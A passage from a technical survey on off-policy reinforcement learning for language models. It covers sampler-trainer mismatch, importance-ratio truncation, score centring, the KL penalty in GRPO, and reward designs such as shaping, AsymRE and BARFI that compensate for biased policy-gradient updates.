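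Taking the root removes most of the correction as well as most of the variance. If the log-probability gaps in a 445-token response add up to −8.9 nats, the exact ratio is about 1/7,300, but the geometric mean of the token ratios is 0.98. GSPO can still use this mean to clip whole responses whose probability has changed too much, but weighting by it hardly changes the average update.

### Truncating and masking

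To limit the variance, most methods either truncate the ratios at a cap, as V-trace does, or mask them, setting any ratio above the cap to 0. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that truncation improved ordinary training and stabilised training with heavily quantised samplers.

A fixed cap affects mostly tokens that the model considers unlikely. Yu and colleagues show this by writing a token's ratio as

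p + (1 − p) · D,

where p is the trainer's probability of the token and D is its odds under the trainer divided by its odds under the sampler. If D = 3, the ratio is 1.2 for a token with p = 0.9 and 2.8 for one with p = 0.1. A cap of 2 truncates only the second, although the two programs disagree equally about both. Their own method caps D instead, at 3.3, so the cap on the ratio is higher for unlikely tokens.

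They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three runs.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Token ratio truncated at 2 | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
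| Token ratio masked outside a range | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| Whole-response ratio truncated | 32.28 | 35.95 | 68.99 |
| GSPO | 28.90 | 36.47 | 69.23 |
| Cap on D | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

Most differences are small, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.2 to 2.5 points, so the ranking in the middle of the table is unreliable. The exact token ratio, which has no truncation bias, did worse than no correction on one model. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the variance from rare, very large ratios.

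Their ablations on the first model give clearer evidence of bias. A fixed cap of 1.13 truncated 4.3% of tokens, about as many as the cap on D did, but average accuracy fell to 8.88%, below the untrained model's 28.93%. In another test, they kept the cap on D but raised the weights of tokens with very small ratios, and accuracy fell to 6.01%. Ratios below 1 had accounted for only 0.04% of the variance, so added noise is an unlikely cause of this drop. Both changes give too much relative weight to tokens that the sampler prefers.

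### A pull towards the sampler

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* explains why a small bias of this kind can destroy a model. If every response earns a reward of 1, there is nothing to learn, and the exact update averages zero. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and the trainer picks the first with probability p = σ(θ) while the sampler picks it with probability q. The average uncorrected update is then q − p, which trains the model to imitate the sampler, as in the earlier one-step task. With a fixed sampler, this would stop harmlessly at p = q. But the sampler receives the trainer's new weights after each update. If its rounding errors always add 0.05 to θ, q stays above p and p keeps rising. With a step size of 1, p goes from 0.5 to 0.9 in about 270 updates, although both tokens earn the same reward.

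In general, the average update after a given prefix is

(average advantage) · (average score) + (covariance of advantage and score).

The first term, the drift, does not depend on which tokens led to higher rewards, and it vanishes on-policy because the average score is then zero. GRPO makes the advantages average to zero over each prompt's responses, but not after each prefix. A prefix that already contains a mistake usually has a negative average advantage, so the drift pushes the trainer away from the sampler after such a prefix.

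Score centring removes the drift by subtracting, for each prefix, the average score under the sampler's next-token distribution. The algorithm can compute this average because the vocabulary is finite, though in practice it stores only the sampler's 128 most likely tokens. The subtracted amount does not depend on which token the sampler drew, so the method avoids the variance of importance ratios.

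In a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the uncorrected update trained stably with an 8-bit sampler and reached 58% training accuracy. When the sampler also stored its memory of earlier tokens in 4 bits, the uncorrected update collapsed within 200 steps, while score centring reached 52% and truncated ratios reached 51%. Under the most severe quantisation, score centring reached 30%, truncated ratios reached 12%, and no other method reached 5%. Score centring uses neither ratios nor truncation, so its success is good evidence that bias, not noise, caused the collapses. But the mismatch was deliberately severe and the responses were short. The paper uses these runs as a stand-in for longer training with a milder mismatch, which it did not test.

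*Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) describes a feedback loop between a growing mismatch and a deteriorating model. Returning to an earlier checkpoint or changing the training data did not prevent the collapse.

### Removing the mismatch itself

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact, a sampler that removes the mismatch by computing exactly the same token probabilities as the trainer. The paper compares VeXact with vLLM, a standard inference engine, by training Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems using REINFORCE. After step 280 of the vLLM run, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and the reward on problems from a 2024 competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the two rewards rose to 0.753 and 0.534.

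Neither run used importance ratios, so noisy ratios cannot explain the collapse. However, VeXact removes two problems at once. A mismatch between the trainer and the sampler biases the gradient. It also means that the weights that work best in the trainer may not work best in the sampler, which produces the answers users see. Qi and colleagues call this second problem the deployment gap, and importance ratios cannot close it.

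The same paper ran GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B with two ways of computing the ratio in PPO's surrogate. The first divides by the probability that the trainer computes for the old weights. Every ratio is therefore 1 on the first pass over a batch, and the numerical gap between sampler and trainer stays uncorrected. Training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to nearly zero. The second divides by the probability that the sampler recorded, so the clipped ratio corrects for the gap token by token. Reward still fell to about 0.4, while with VeXact it stayed near 0.93.

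The paper attributes the second failure to updates that exploit the trainer's rounding errors without improving the sampler's behavior. In the first ten steps of another run, 17.3% of tokens changed probability against the sign of their advantage, whereas none did with VeXact. This suggests that numerical error caused the failure, as well as the missing importance weight. Clipping and the uncorrected prefixes may also have contributed to the fall in reward.

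Qi and colleagues reduce the mismatch by switching from BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, to the older FP16. BF16 cannot represent any number between 1 and about 1.008. FP16 has a narrower range but is eight times more precise, so the next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.001. Qi and colleagues report that FP16 made training more stable and more effective across several algorithms and models. Higher precision did not by itself improve the answers. Before this training, one model scored 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in the even more precise FP32 on the same competition problems.

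Yu and colleagues found much less benefit from FP16. Their FP16 runs scored only 0.03 to 0.27 points higher than runs with no correction, which is within the variation between runs. Higher precision does not guarantee that the two programs use the same experts, and the uncorrected runs in these tests had not collapsed, so there was less for FP16 to fix.

### Stale samplers

Li and colleagues compared a quantised sampler with a stale one on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. Each run lasted 40 steps, and the stale sampler kept its original weights throughout. The table gives the test accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B, which started at 8.2%.

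| Correction | Quantised sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Token ratio truncated at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| On-policy training | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Removing the drift was enough to match on-policy training with the quantised sampler but not with the stale one, where score centring still averages over the old policy's tokens, prefixes and completions. The remaining bias grows as the trainer moves away from that policy, and it also affects the next update, which can move the trainer further.

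Li and colleagues separated the bias from noise by comparing each corrected gradient with the on-policy one, using the difference between two independent on-policy gradients as a measure of noise. The bias with score centring grew in proportion to the distance the trainer had moved and reached 2.5 times the noise by step 40, while the bias with token ratios stayed within the noise.

But the token ratios failed on the larger Qwen3-1.7B. At step 11, their effective sample size fell below half of the batch and the policy began to move away from the on-policy one. By step 40, accuracy had fallen from 33.4% to 0.5%, compared with 57.6% for on-policy training. Giving the sampler new weights whenever the effective sample size fell below half raised the final accuracy to 36.6%, although one of three runs still collapsed. Accuracy reached 51.9% with a method that combines this refresh rule with centring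 the numerical gap and clipping the ratio for the change in weights.

Without the refreshes, two of the three runs of the combined method fell below their starting accuracy. About 90% of the divergence from the original model then came from tokens that the original model gave a probability below 0.001. The stale sampler almost never produced such tokens, so the data contained almost no examples of them that ratios, clipping or centring could correct.

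The choice of denominator also matters. Li and colleagues ran PPO with ratios that divided by the trainer's own probability at the start of each batch. These ratios did not account for the sampler's lag, and accuracy fell to zero when the sampler was stale. PPO had trained successfully on stale data in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the reference policy, since dividing by the probability under the sampler's weights includes the lag in the ratio.

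Smaller updates help because the trainer moves less between refreshes. When Li and colleagues halved the learning rate, the trainer took twice as many steps to move the same distance. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that importance corrections sometimes only delayed a collapse, and proposes a learning-rate schedule instead. Small steps and frequent refreshes limit how far the uncorrected update can go wrong before new data arrive, but they don't make it exact.

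### The KL penalty in GRPO

GRPO often subtracts a penalty from the reward objective to keep the policy π close to a reference policy π_ref, usually the model from before this training. The penalty is a factor β times the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over π's own tokens. GRPO estimates this divergence from each sampled token by

k₃ = u − log u − 1, with u = π_ref/π.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that the average of k₃ is exactly the KL divergence if the tokens come from π. But *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that GRPO omits the importance ratio on the k₃ term, so its gradient is not generally that of the intended objective.

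The error is there even when the data are on-policy. Differentiating k₃ for a fixed token gives (1 − u)∇log π. Averaged over π, this is −Σ π_ref ∇log π, which is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. If ρ = π/b is the importance ratio, differentiating ρk₃ instead gives

ρ∇log π · (u − log u − 1) + ρ(1 − u)∇log π = ρ · log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π,

whose average over b's tokens is the gradient of the intended penalty. On-policy, ρ equals 1, but its derivative is not zero, and leaving out the ratio also leaves out that derivative.

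The two penalties can differ greatly. Suppose there are only two tokens, and let p and r be the first token's probabilities under the policy and the reference. The gradient of the intended penalty is p(1 − p) times the log-odds of p minus the log-odds of r, while the gradient of GRPO's penalty is p − r.

| Policy p | Reference r | Intended gradient | GRPO's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1.73 | 0.50 |
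| 0.001 | 0.5 | −0.007 | −0.50 |

GRPO's version therefore does less to stop the policy from adopting a token that the reference almost never uses, and far more to stop it from abandoning one that the reference uses often. The policy's final probabilities also differ. Suppose the first token earns a reward of 1, the second earns 0, and r = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the final probability of the second token is 0.04% under the intended penalty and 8.9% under GRPO's. With β = 0.5, GRPO's penalty instead makes the second token less likely than intended, at about 41% rather than 55%.

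Reusing a batch adds a second error, because the tokens being averaged then come from an older policy. Some researchers avoid both errors by dropping the penalty. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) drops it in its main experiments because training for complex reasoning often requires the policy to move far from where it started.

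## Which changes to the reward can cancel the bias

A designer who cannot change a biased algorithm can still change the reward it learns from. The primary reward is the one that correctly specifies what the designer wants. The designer looks for a compensating reward, which leads the biased algorithm to do well on the primary reward.

A modified reward can cancel the bias in three senses. It can make the biased update equal to the exact one at every value of the policy's parameters, so that learning proceeds as it would under the corrected algorithm. It can make the two updates equal at a single parameter value, in which case they agree for one step but may then diverge and lead to different final policies. Or it can lead to the same final policy even though the updates differ along the way.

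### Shaping with the learner's own discount

The best-known safe way to change a reward is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(Sₜ₊₁) − Φ(Sₜ) to the reward at step t. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any policy optimal for the shaped discounted return is also optimal for the original one.

This kind of shaping does nothing about the missing outer discount. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, prove as their Property 1 that it leaves the expected discount-dropped update unchanged. The proof adds up the extra rewards from step t onward with the inner discount:

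(γΦ(Sₜ₊₁) − Φ(Sₜ)) + γ(γΦ(Sₜ₊₂) − Φ(Sₜ₊₁)) + … = −Φ(Sₜ)

Every later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, and the potential at the end of the episode is 0. The remaining term depends on the state but not on the action, so it acts as a baseline and does not change the average update.

Shaping can still lower or raise the variance. In a one-step task, a positive potential raises the variance if it is more than twice as large as every reward. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may happen when a designer uses the optimal values as potentials while the policy is still poor.

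Potentials also cannot depend on the action, which excludes hints such as "push left here". Gupta and colleagues tried replacing the potential with a bonus for certain actions in CartPole, a pole-balancing task with a maximum return of 500. When the bonus favoured the actions of a good policy, adding it directly to the reward gave an average return of 499, but using it for shaping gave 9. When it favoured the actions of a bad policy, adding it directly gave 9 and using it for shaping gave 500.

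They explain the reversal by noting that the shaped bonus is negative when γ is below 1. The sum above suggests a more direct explanation. After the cancellation, only the negative of the current action's bonus remains, so shaping penalises the actions that the bonus was supposed to encourage.

Property 1 requires the shaping to use the learner's own inner discount and the actions in the data to come from the policy being improved. A reward change that breaks either condition can alter the update.

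### A reward that fades with time

If the designer can set the inner discount to 1, there is a simple way to recover the exact gradient of J_γ. The designer replaces the reward Rₜ with γᵗRₜ. With ψₜ for the score at step t, the biased update becomes

Σₜ ψₜ (γᵗRₜ + γᵗ⁺¹Rₜ₊₁ + …) = Σₜ γᵗ ψₜ (Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + …).

The right-hand side is the exact update, and the two sides are equal in every recorded episode, not just on average. This reward therefore meets the strictest standard for any policy and has the same variance as the exact update. For the warehouse robot at γ = 0.9, it only lowers the reward for the heavy box from 3 to 2.43.

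The robot reaches each state at a fixed step, but in most tasks the same state can occur at different steps, so the reward has to depend on the time step. In their proofs, Gupta and colleagues include time in the state where the task requires it. A critic would also need the time step, because the same state is worth less when the agent reaches it later.

The change also makes the weights on late time steps small again, so late data contribute as little to learning as they do when the algorithm itself multiplies the update by γᵗ. A designer who wants to optimize the undiscounted return J doesn't need this reward and can keep the primary one with an inner discount of 1.

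If the inner discount has to stay at γ, the reward γᵗRₜ discounts later rewards twice. The learner would instead need

γᵗ (Rₜ + γ(1 − γ)V(Sₜ₊₁)),

where V is the current policy's discounted value. With this reward, the expected discounted sum from step t is γᵗQ(Sₜ, Aₜ), as the exact update requires. But V changes whenever the policy does, so the reward would have to change with it.

### Undiscounted shaping in the pessimal example

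In Nota and Thomas's pessimal example, the inner discount is 0, so the learner ignores the reward of plus or minus 100 that follows its second choice. Suppose the designer gives the good last state a potential of +100, the bad one −100 and all other states 0. Shaping with the learner's own discount would subtract the same number from both actions in each last state and change nothing. Undiscounted shaping adds Φ(Sₜ₊₁) − Φ(Sₜ) instead, which gives these rewards:

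| State | Action a₁ | Action a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | −1 |
| Second | −2 + 100 = 98 | 2 − 100 = −98 |
| Good last state | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 − 100 = 0 |
| Bad last state | −100 + 100 = 0 | −100 + 100 = 0 |

Shaping moves the large reward one step earlier, to the choice that determines it, without changing the undiscounted return of any episode. The two actions now differ in value by 2 in the first state and by 98 − (−98) = 196 in the second, so the update changes from −2p(1 − p) to 198p(1 − p). The new update equals the gradient of J at every parameter value.

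The potentials can be far from accurate and still lead to the best policy. With potentials of +c and −c, the update is (2c − 2)p(1 − p). Setting c = 100 gives the gradient of J, and c = 2 gives the gradient of J_γ. Any c above 1 makes the policy converge to always choosing a₁. If c is below 1, it still converges to the worst policy.

The same repair works in the 1,101-step version at γ = 0.99, where every state between the second decision and the final reward must have a potential equal to that reward. The learner then receives plus or minus 100 as soon as it makes the second decision. At the end, the loss of the potential cancels the original reward.

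A more general result lies behind this. Let U(s) be the undiscounted value of state s under the current policy. If the designer uses U as the potential, the shaped reward is

Rₜ + U(Sₜ₊₁) − U(Sₜ).

The changed reward averages the action's undiscounted advantage at the step where the action is taken, and zero at every later step. Discounting the later rewards therefore changes nothing on average, so the discount-dropped update is the exact gradient of J for any inner discount.

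The bias is easy to cancel in the pessimal example because the values of its last states do not depend on the policy. In most tasks U depends on the policy, so the designer would have to keep estimating undiscounted values during training. Those values are hard to predict, which leads people to discount.

### Subtracting a constant from logged rewards

Missing importance ratios break the other condition of Property 1, because another policy chose the actions. In the two-action example, the behaviour policy b takes a₁ nine times out of ten, the rewards are 1 and 2, and p is the learned policy's probability of a₁. Subtracting a constant v from both rewards is potential-based shaping in a task with a single state and step. On-policy, it would not change the average update. Here the uncorrected update becomes

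0.9(1 − v)(1 − p) − 0.1(2 − v)p.

| Subtracted constant v | Uncorrected update | Where p settles | Average primary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 − 1.1p | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 − 0.2p | 0.45 | 1.55 |
| 1 | −0.1p | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | −0.45 + 0.4p | 0 | 2 |

Subtracting 1 leads to the better action, although the resulting update is −0.1p rather than the exact −p(1 − p). Every update in the table equals the exact one at p = 0.9, because the policy there equals b and every importance ratio is 1. The subtraction works by reducing the reward for a₁ to 0, so the learner only imitates the records of a₂.

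Any constant from 1 to 2 works from any starting policy. Above 2, both rewards are negative, and a policy that starts out almost always taking a₁ can get stuck there. For v = 3, this happens if p starts above about 0.95.

This repair is consistent with the theorem in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that, without a KL penalty, an update needs the ratios for the whole trajectory. The theorem covers only updates that are zero at the best policy, and it exempts any trajectory whose reward equals the baseline. Subtracting 1 exempts a₁. Subtracting 1.5 makes the update −0.45 at p = 0, so the theorem does not apply. The policy still moves to a₂ because a probability cannot fall below 0.

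In tasks with several steps, the designer should subtract the constant from the whole return, because subtracting 1 at every step would penalise long episodes. For the warehouse robot, subtracting at every step would make both the light box and the heavy box, which takes three steps, worth 0.

### Asymmetric REINFORCE

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies the same change for any number of actions, where an action can be a language model's whole response. The paper's algorithm, AsymRE, uses no importance ratios and multiplies each score by the reward minus a tunable baseline v. Lowering v makes the policy learn more from successes and less from failures. The intuition for a low baseline is that another policy's failures are less informative, because the current policy may be unlikely to make the same mistakes.

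For a tabular softmax policy, they work out where the average update leads. Let m be the behaviour policy's average reward. If v is below m, the final probability of action y is

max(0, b(y)(r(y) − v) − τ) / (m − v),

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. When no reward is below v, τ is 0 and the probabilities are proportional to b(y) times the reduced reward. At v = m, only the action with the largest b(y)(r(y) − v) survives, apart from ties. Above m, the outcome can depend on the starting policy.

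With two actions, the survivor at v = m is always the better one, but with three it may not be the best. Suppose the actions earn 0, 1 and 2, and the behaviour policy takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so m = 0.6.

| Baseline v | Final probabilities | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.19 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0, 1, 0 | 1.00 |

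With three actions, no baseline up to 0.6 gives the best action a probability above a third. Subtracting one constant cancels the bias for two actions but not for three, because the constant that reduces the middle action's reward to zero also makes the worst action's reward negative. The policy's response then depends on how often each action appears in the log.

Arnal and colleagues also analyse repeated rounds in which each learned policy collects the data for the next. With a fixed v below m, the average reward never falls from one round to the next, and the policy gradually concentrates on actions that all have the same reward. This is the highest possible reward only if v is below a threshold, which is 4/7 (about 0.57) in the three-action example. Above that threshold, the first round permanently eliminates the best action. A very low baseline v avoids this risk but slows learning.

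Their tests with 100 actions and an average logged reward of 0.54 matched the theory. With a fixed behaviour policy, the learned policies' reward never exceeded about 0.89, although the best action had a reward of 0.999. Over 40 rounds, baselines of 0.54 or more left the policy stuck on a suboptimal action. A baseline of 0.525 also gave a lower final reward than baselines of 0.5 or below.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The sampler received new weights only every 250 steps. For each prompt, the baseline was the average reward of eight responses plus an adjustment δ. Training accuracy tended to rise as δ approached 0 from below, then collapsed once δ reached 0. All seven runs with δ = 0 collapsed, while seven runs with δ = −0.1 trained more stably. The effect on test accuracy was similar but weaker.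 Results from a smaller Qwen model supported the same conclusions.

Lowering the baseline by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the advantage of every response, right or wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) therefore describes AsymRE as ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that makes the model imitate the responses of its older version. Lowering the baseline limits how far the model can drift from its data, which is probably why it prevents collapse. It does not recover the exact gradient, and pulling the model towards the sampler can be harmful, as the earlier example with rounding errors showed.

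*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports an independent comparison in one off-policy setting, where AsymRE averaged 48.4 across seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4. AsymRE scored higher on four of them, including 79.2 against 70.2 on MATH500, but lower on the other three, which use problems from the American AMC and AIME competitions.

### A penalty that makes the data weights irrelevant

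Including a KL penalty in the reward is another way to avoid importance ratios. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* subtracts β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward of each response y, where π_ref is a reference policy. Under the policy that maximises the expected penalised reward, every response that π_ref could produce has the same penalised reward, because responses with higher original rewards have been made more likely relative to π_ref and so receive larger penalties.

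If the baseline is the average penalised reward in the data, every advantage is therefore zero at that policy, and so is the update, however often each response appears in the log. Without the penalty, all the advantages can be zero only if all rewards are equal, because a response with an above-average reward keeps a positive advantage however likely it becomes.

In the two-action example, with b as the reference, the uncorrected update is 0.09 times the difference between the penalised rewards of the two actions (a₁ minus a₂). It moves the policy until the odds of a₂ against a₁ are e^(1/β)/9. The policy then takes a₂ 86% of the time for β = 0.25 and 99.96% of the time for β = 0.1, so one fixed log is enough to get close to the best policy.

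This reward depends on the current policy, but only through the probability of the recorded response, which the algorithm can compute. The final policy maximises the penalised objective rather than the primary reward, and the two are close only if β is small. The paper's finite-data guarantee also requires the log to cover what every policy under consideration might do. Lowering the baseline by a constant, as AsymRE does, weakens this requirement to covering only the policy with which the learner is compared. The paper interprets the lower baseline as pessimism, the usual way for algorithms that learn from fixed logs to avoid overrating actions with little data.

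### Rewards built from action values

Gupta and colleagues make a broader claim, that a suitable reward can make either kind of biased update equal to the exact gradient. Their proofs set the inner discount to 0, so that the learner responds only to the immediate reward, and then choose

r̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) · d_γ(s, a) / d(s, a)  (Property 2, missing outer discount)

r̃(s, a) = Q(s, a) · d_γ(s, a) / d_b(s, a)  (Property 3, missing importance ratios).

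Here d_γ(s, a) is how often the target policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t weighted by γᵗ. The denominators are the undiscounted frequencies in the data, which the target policy generates in Property 2 and the behaviour policy generates in Property 3. The biased update weights each state-action pair by its frequency in the data, which cancels the denominator and leaves the score times Q, weighted by d_γ. This is the exact gradient of J_γ.

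In Property 2, the target policy's action probabilities cancel, so the ratio equals the state weight that Che and colleagues estimate with a second network. For the pessimal example, this weight is 1 in the first state and 0 afterwards. The reward is then plus or minus 1 for the first choice and 0 for all later choices, and the update has the correct value, 2p(1 − p).

Property 3 gives rewards of p/0.9 for a₁ and 2(1 − p)/0.1 for a₂ in the two-action example. The uncorrected update is

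0.9 · (p/0.9) · (1 − p) + 0.1 · (2(1 − p)/0.1) · (−p) = p(1 − p) − 2p(1 − p) = −p(1 − p),

which is the corrected update. But each new reward is just the old one multiplied by the importance ratio. At p = 0.5, for example, the rewards are 0.56 and 10. The method has moved the ratio from the algorithm into the reward, and the variance is the same as before. In longer tasks, a ratio of visit frequencies usually varies less than a product of importance ratios, but someone has to estimate it.

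### A different reward for every policy

The rewards in both properties depend on the current policy's action values and visit frequencies. The proofs therefore show that for every parameter value there is a reward that makes the updates equal. A designer who wants to set the reward before training would need a single reward that works for all parameter values, and the proofs do not show that one exists.

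The compensating rewards also contain the action values, Q, that the learner is trying to estimate. An algorithm that knew Q and the visit frequencies could compute the exact gradient without such rewards. With an inner discount of 0, a reward built from Q serves as a critic.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They assume a sufficiently expressive reward function, but caution in their Remark 2 that realisability and identifiability still matter. The family of rewards considered may not contain the desired one (realisability), and even if it does, the learner may not be able to single it out (identifiability).

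In some tasks, no fixed reward can match the exact update everywhere. In the two-action example with fixed rewards x and y, the uncorrected update, 0.9x(1 − p) − 0.1yp, is linear in p. The exact update, −p(1 − p), is quadratic, so the two can agree at no more than two values of p.

Nota and Thomas's two-state example leads to a similar conclusion for the missing outer discount. Let w be the difference between the two actions' rewards in the second state, and g the learner's inner discount. The second component of the update is wσ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), so matching the gradient of J_γ requires w = γ. The part of the first component that depends on θ₂ is gwσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), so gw must also equal γ. When γ > 0, both conditions can hold only if g = 1. The reward that fades with time meets this requirement, but Gupta and colleagues restrict the inner discount to values below 1. In this example, therefore, no fixed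 reward within their framework can reproduce the exact update at every parameter value.

A reward that matches the exact update at one policy can produce wrong updates if it stays fixed as the policy changes. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot with separate probabilities at the dock and the shelf currently lifts the heavy box on a tenth of its visits to the shelf. Property 2 then gives a reward of 0.24 for driving on from the dock, compared with 1 for taking the light box. If the designer keeps these rewards fixed, the robot learns to lift heavy boxes at the shelf but also learns to stop at the dock with the light one. Recomputing the reward as the robot improves would raise the reward for driving on to as much as 2.43.

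In the two-action example, if the rewards are computed at p = 0.5 and then held fixed, the policy settles at p = 1/3. Recomputing them at p = 1/3 moves it to p = 0.2. Each round doubles the odds of a₂. Collecting fresh data from each learned policy would have the same effect, but here every round uses the same log.

### What a fixed reward can achieve

Reaching the right final policy is easier than matching the exact update everywhere. In the two-action example, the best policy has p = 0, and the Property 3 rewards computed there are 0 for a₁ and 20 for a₂. Up to scale, these are the rewards left after subtracting 1, and training with them leads to a₂ from any starting point.

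Gupta and colleagues note that a reward close to the optimal action values would let the agent identify the best action in each state immediately. Such a reward is enough with on-policy data, a tabular policy and an inner discount of 0, provided that the agent keeps visiting every state. It is not enough when importance ratios are missing. In the two-action example, the original rewards are already the optimal action values, but the uncorrected update still favors a₁. A reward of 1 for the best action and 0 for all others would work in that example, because the agent would then learn by imitating the best recorded actions.

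The repaired examples show that rough knowledge can be enough to choose a change to the reward when the best policy always takes the same action. This matters because a designer who knew the best action in every state would have little need for reinforcement learning. In the pessimal example, any potential above 1 works, although the true value is 100. In the two-action example, any constant between the two rewards works. Having a range of values that work also helps methods that search for a compensating reward automatically.

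When the best policy is a compromise between states, the reward has to be set more precisely. For the robot that cannot distinguish the dock from the shelf, the discount-dropped update at γ = 0.9 converges to a lifting probability of about 0.74, above the 2/3 that maximises J. Lowering the reward for the light box from 1 to 0.62 changes this probability to exactly 2/3, and no other value does if the heavy box still earns 3.

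This correction works only for one combination of algorithm and γ. If γ is raised to 0.99, the robot with the lowered reward settles at 0.61, further from the optimum than the 0.67 it would reach with the primary reward. If the algorithm is repaired to follow the exact gradient of J, the robot with the lowered reward settles at 0.60. By contrast, the shaping in the pessimal example and the constant in the two-action example leave the ranking of policies by undiscounted return unchanged, so an exact learner for J could use the same rewards and still find the best policy.

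## Learning a compensating reward

When the right compensating reward is hard to work out by hand, a designer can search for it automatically. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the score the designer uses to judge the agent. They defined the optimal reward as the reward in a given set that leads a particular agent to the highest average score. Because the definition depends on the agent, two agents in the same task may need different rewards.

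### Rewards for limited agents

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its score rises by 1 each time it eats. Drinking earns nothing, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. They tested 3,240 reward functions on agents with a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely score-based one penalised thirst. The penalty helped because the agents' lifetimes were short; with unlimited time, their learning algorithm would have found the best policy from the score alone.

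In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) limited what the agent could see. The agent is a bird that searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. Whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird cannot see a worm until reaching it, and it plans as if its observations were the full state.

| Agent | Worms per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
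| Rewarded only for eating | 0.9 |
| Acting at random | 600 |
| With the best reward found | 7,450 |
| Keeping track of where the worm could be | 11,530 |

The best reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and gave actions that the bird had not recently taken in its current state a weight of 0.989. The second term depends on the bird's history, so it supplies some of the memory that the bird lacks.

In a version where the bird could see the worm but plan only a limited number of steps ahead, a better reward helped at intermediate planning depths. It made no difference once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which is enough to reach the worm from anywhere. If the same is true of biased updates, a compensating reward stops being useful once the designer corrects the update.

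*Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, defines weak mitigation of an agent's limits as the existence of such a better reward. This definition ignores the work of finding the reward, which was substantial when researchers had to test thousands of candidates. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaced exhaustive search with gradient steps on the reward's parameters while the agent runs.

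### BARFI's two loops

Gupta and colleagues apply the idea to biased policy-gradient algorithms. Their method, BARFI (behavior alignment reward function's implicit optimization), has two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy on a learned reward with a learned inner discount g. The outer loop adjusts the reward and g to raise the policy's return on the primary reward. The learned reward has the form

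φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · (primary reward) + φ₃(s) · (auxiliary reward).

The auxiliary reward is a hint from the designer, such as a bonus for imitating a known controller. If the hint is misleading, the outer loop can set φ₃ to 0.

The outer loop maximises

(primary return of the policy that the inner loop produces) − λg.

The penalty λg selects among rewards that lead to equally good policies. A policy trained with a small g responds mainly to immediate rewards, so it can do well on the primary reward only if the learned reward favours good actions straight away. The penalty also moves g towards 0, the value used in the proofs that a suitable reward can reproduce the exact update.

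However, the effect of its weight, λ, depends on the size of the return. In Mountain Car, where the primary return is at most 1, Gupta and colleagues set λ to 0.25. Under the objective above, lowering g from 0.99 to 0 would offset the loss of almost a quarter of the maximum return. In CartPole, they used λ = 4, which is negligible compared with the maximum return of 500.

### Differentiating through the inner loop

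To improve the reward by gradient steps, the outer loop needs to know how the final policy changes when the reward changes. BARFI finds this without retracing the inner loop's steps. Write U(θ, φ) for the expected inner update, with policy parameters θ and reward parameters φ. The inner loop stops at a point θ* where U = 0. After a small change in φ, θ* must move so that U stays at zero:

H · dθ* + A · dφ = 0, so dθ*/dφ = −H⁻¹A,

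where H is the derivative of U with respect to θ, and A is its derivative with respect to φ. If v is the gradient of the primary return with respect to θ, the outer gradient is −vH⁻¹A. Because it follows from the condition U = 0, it is called an implicit gradient.

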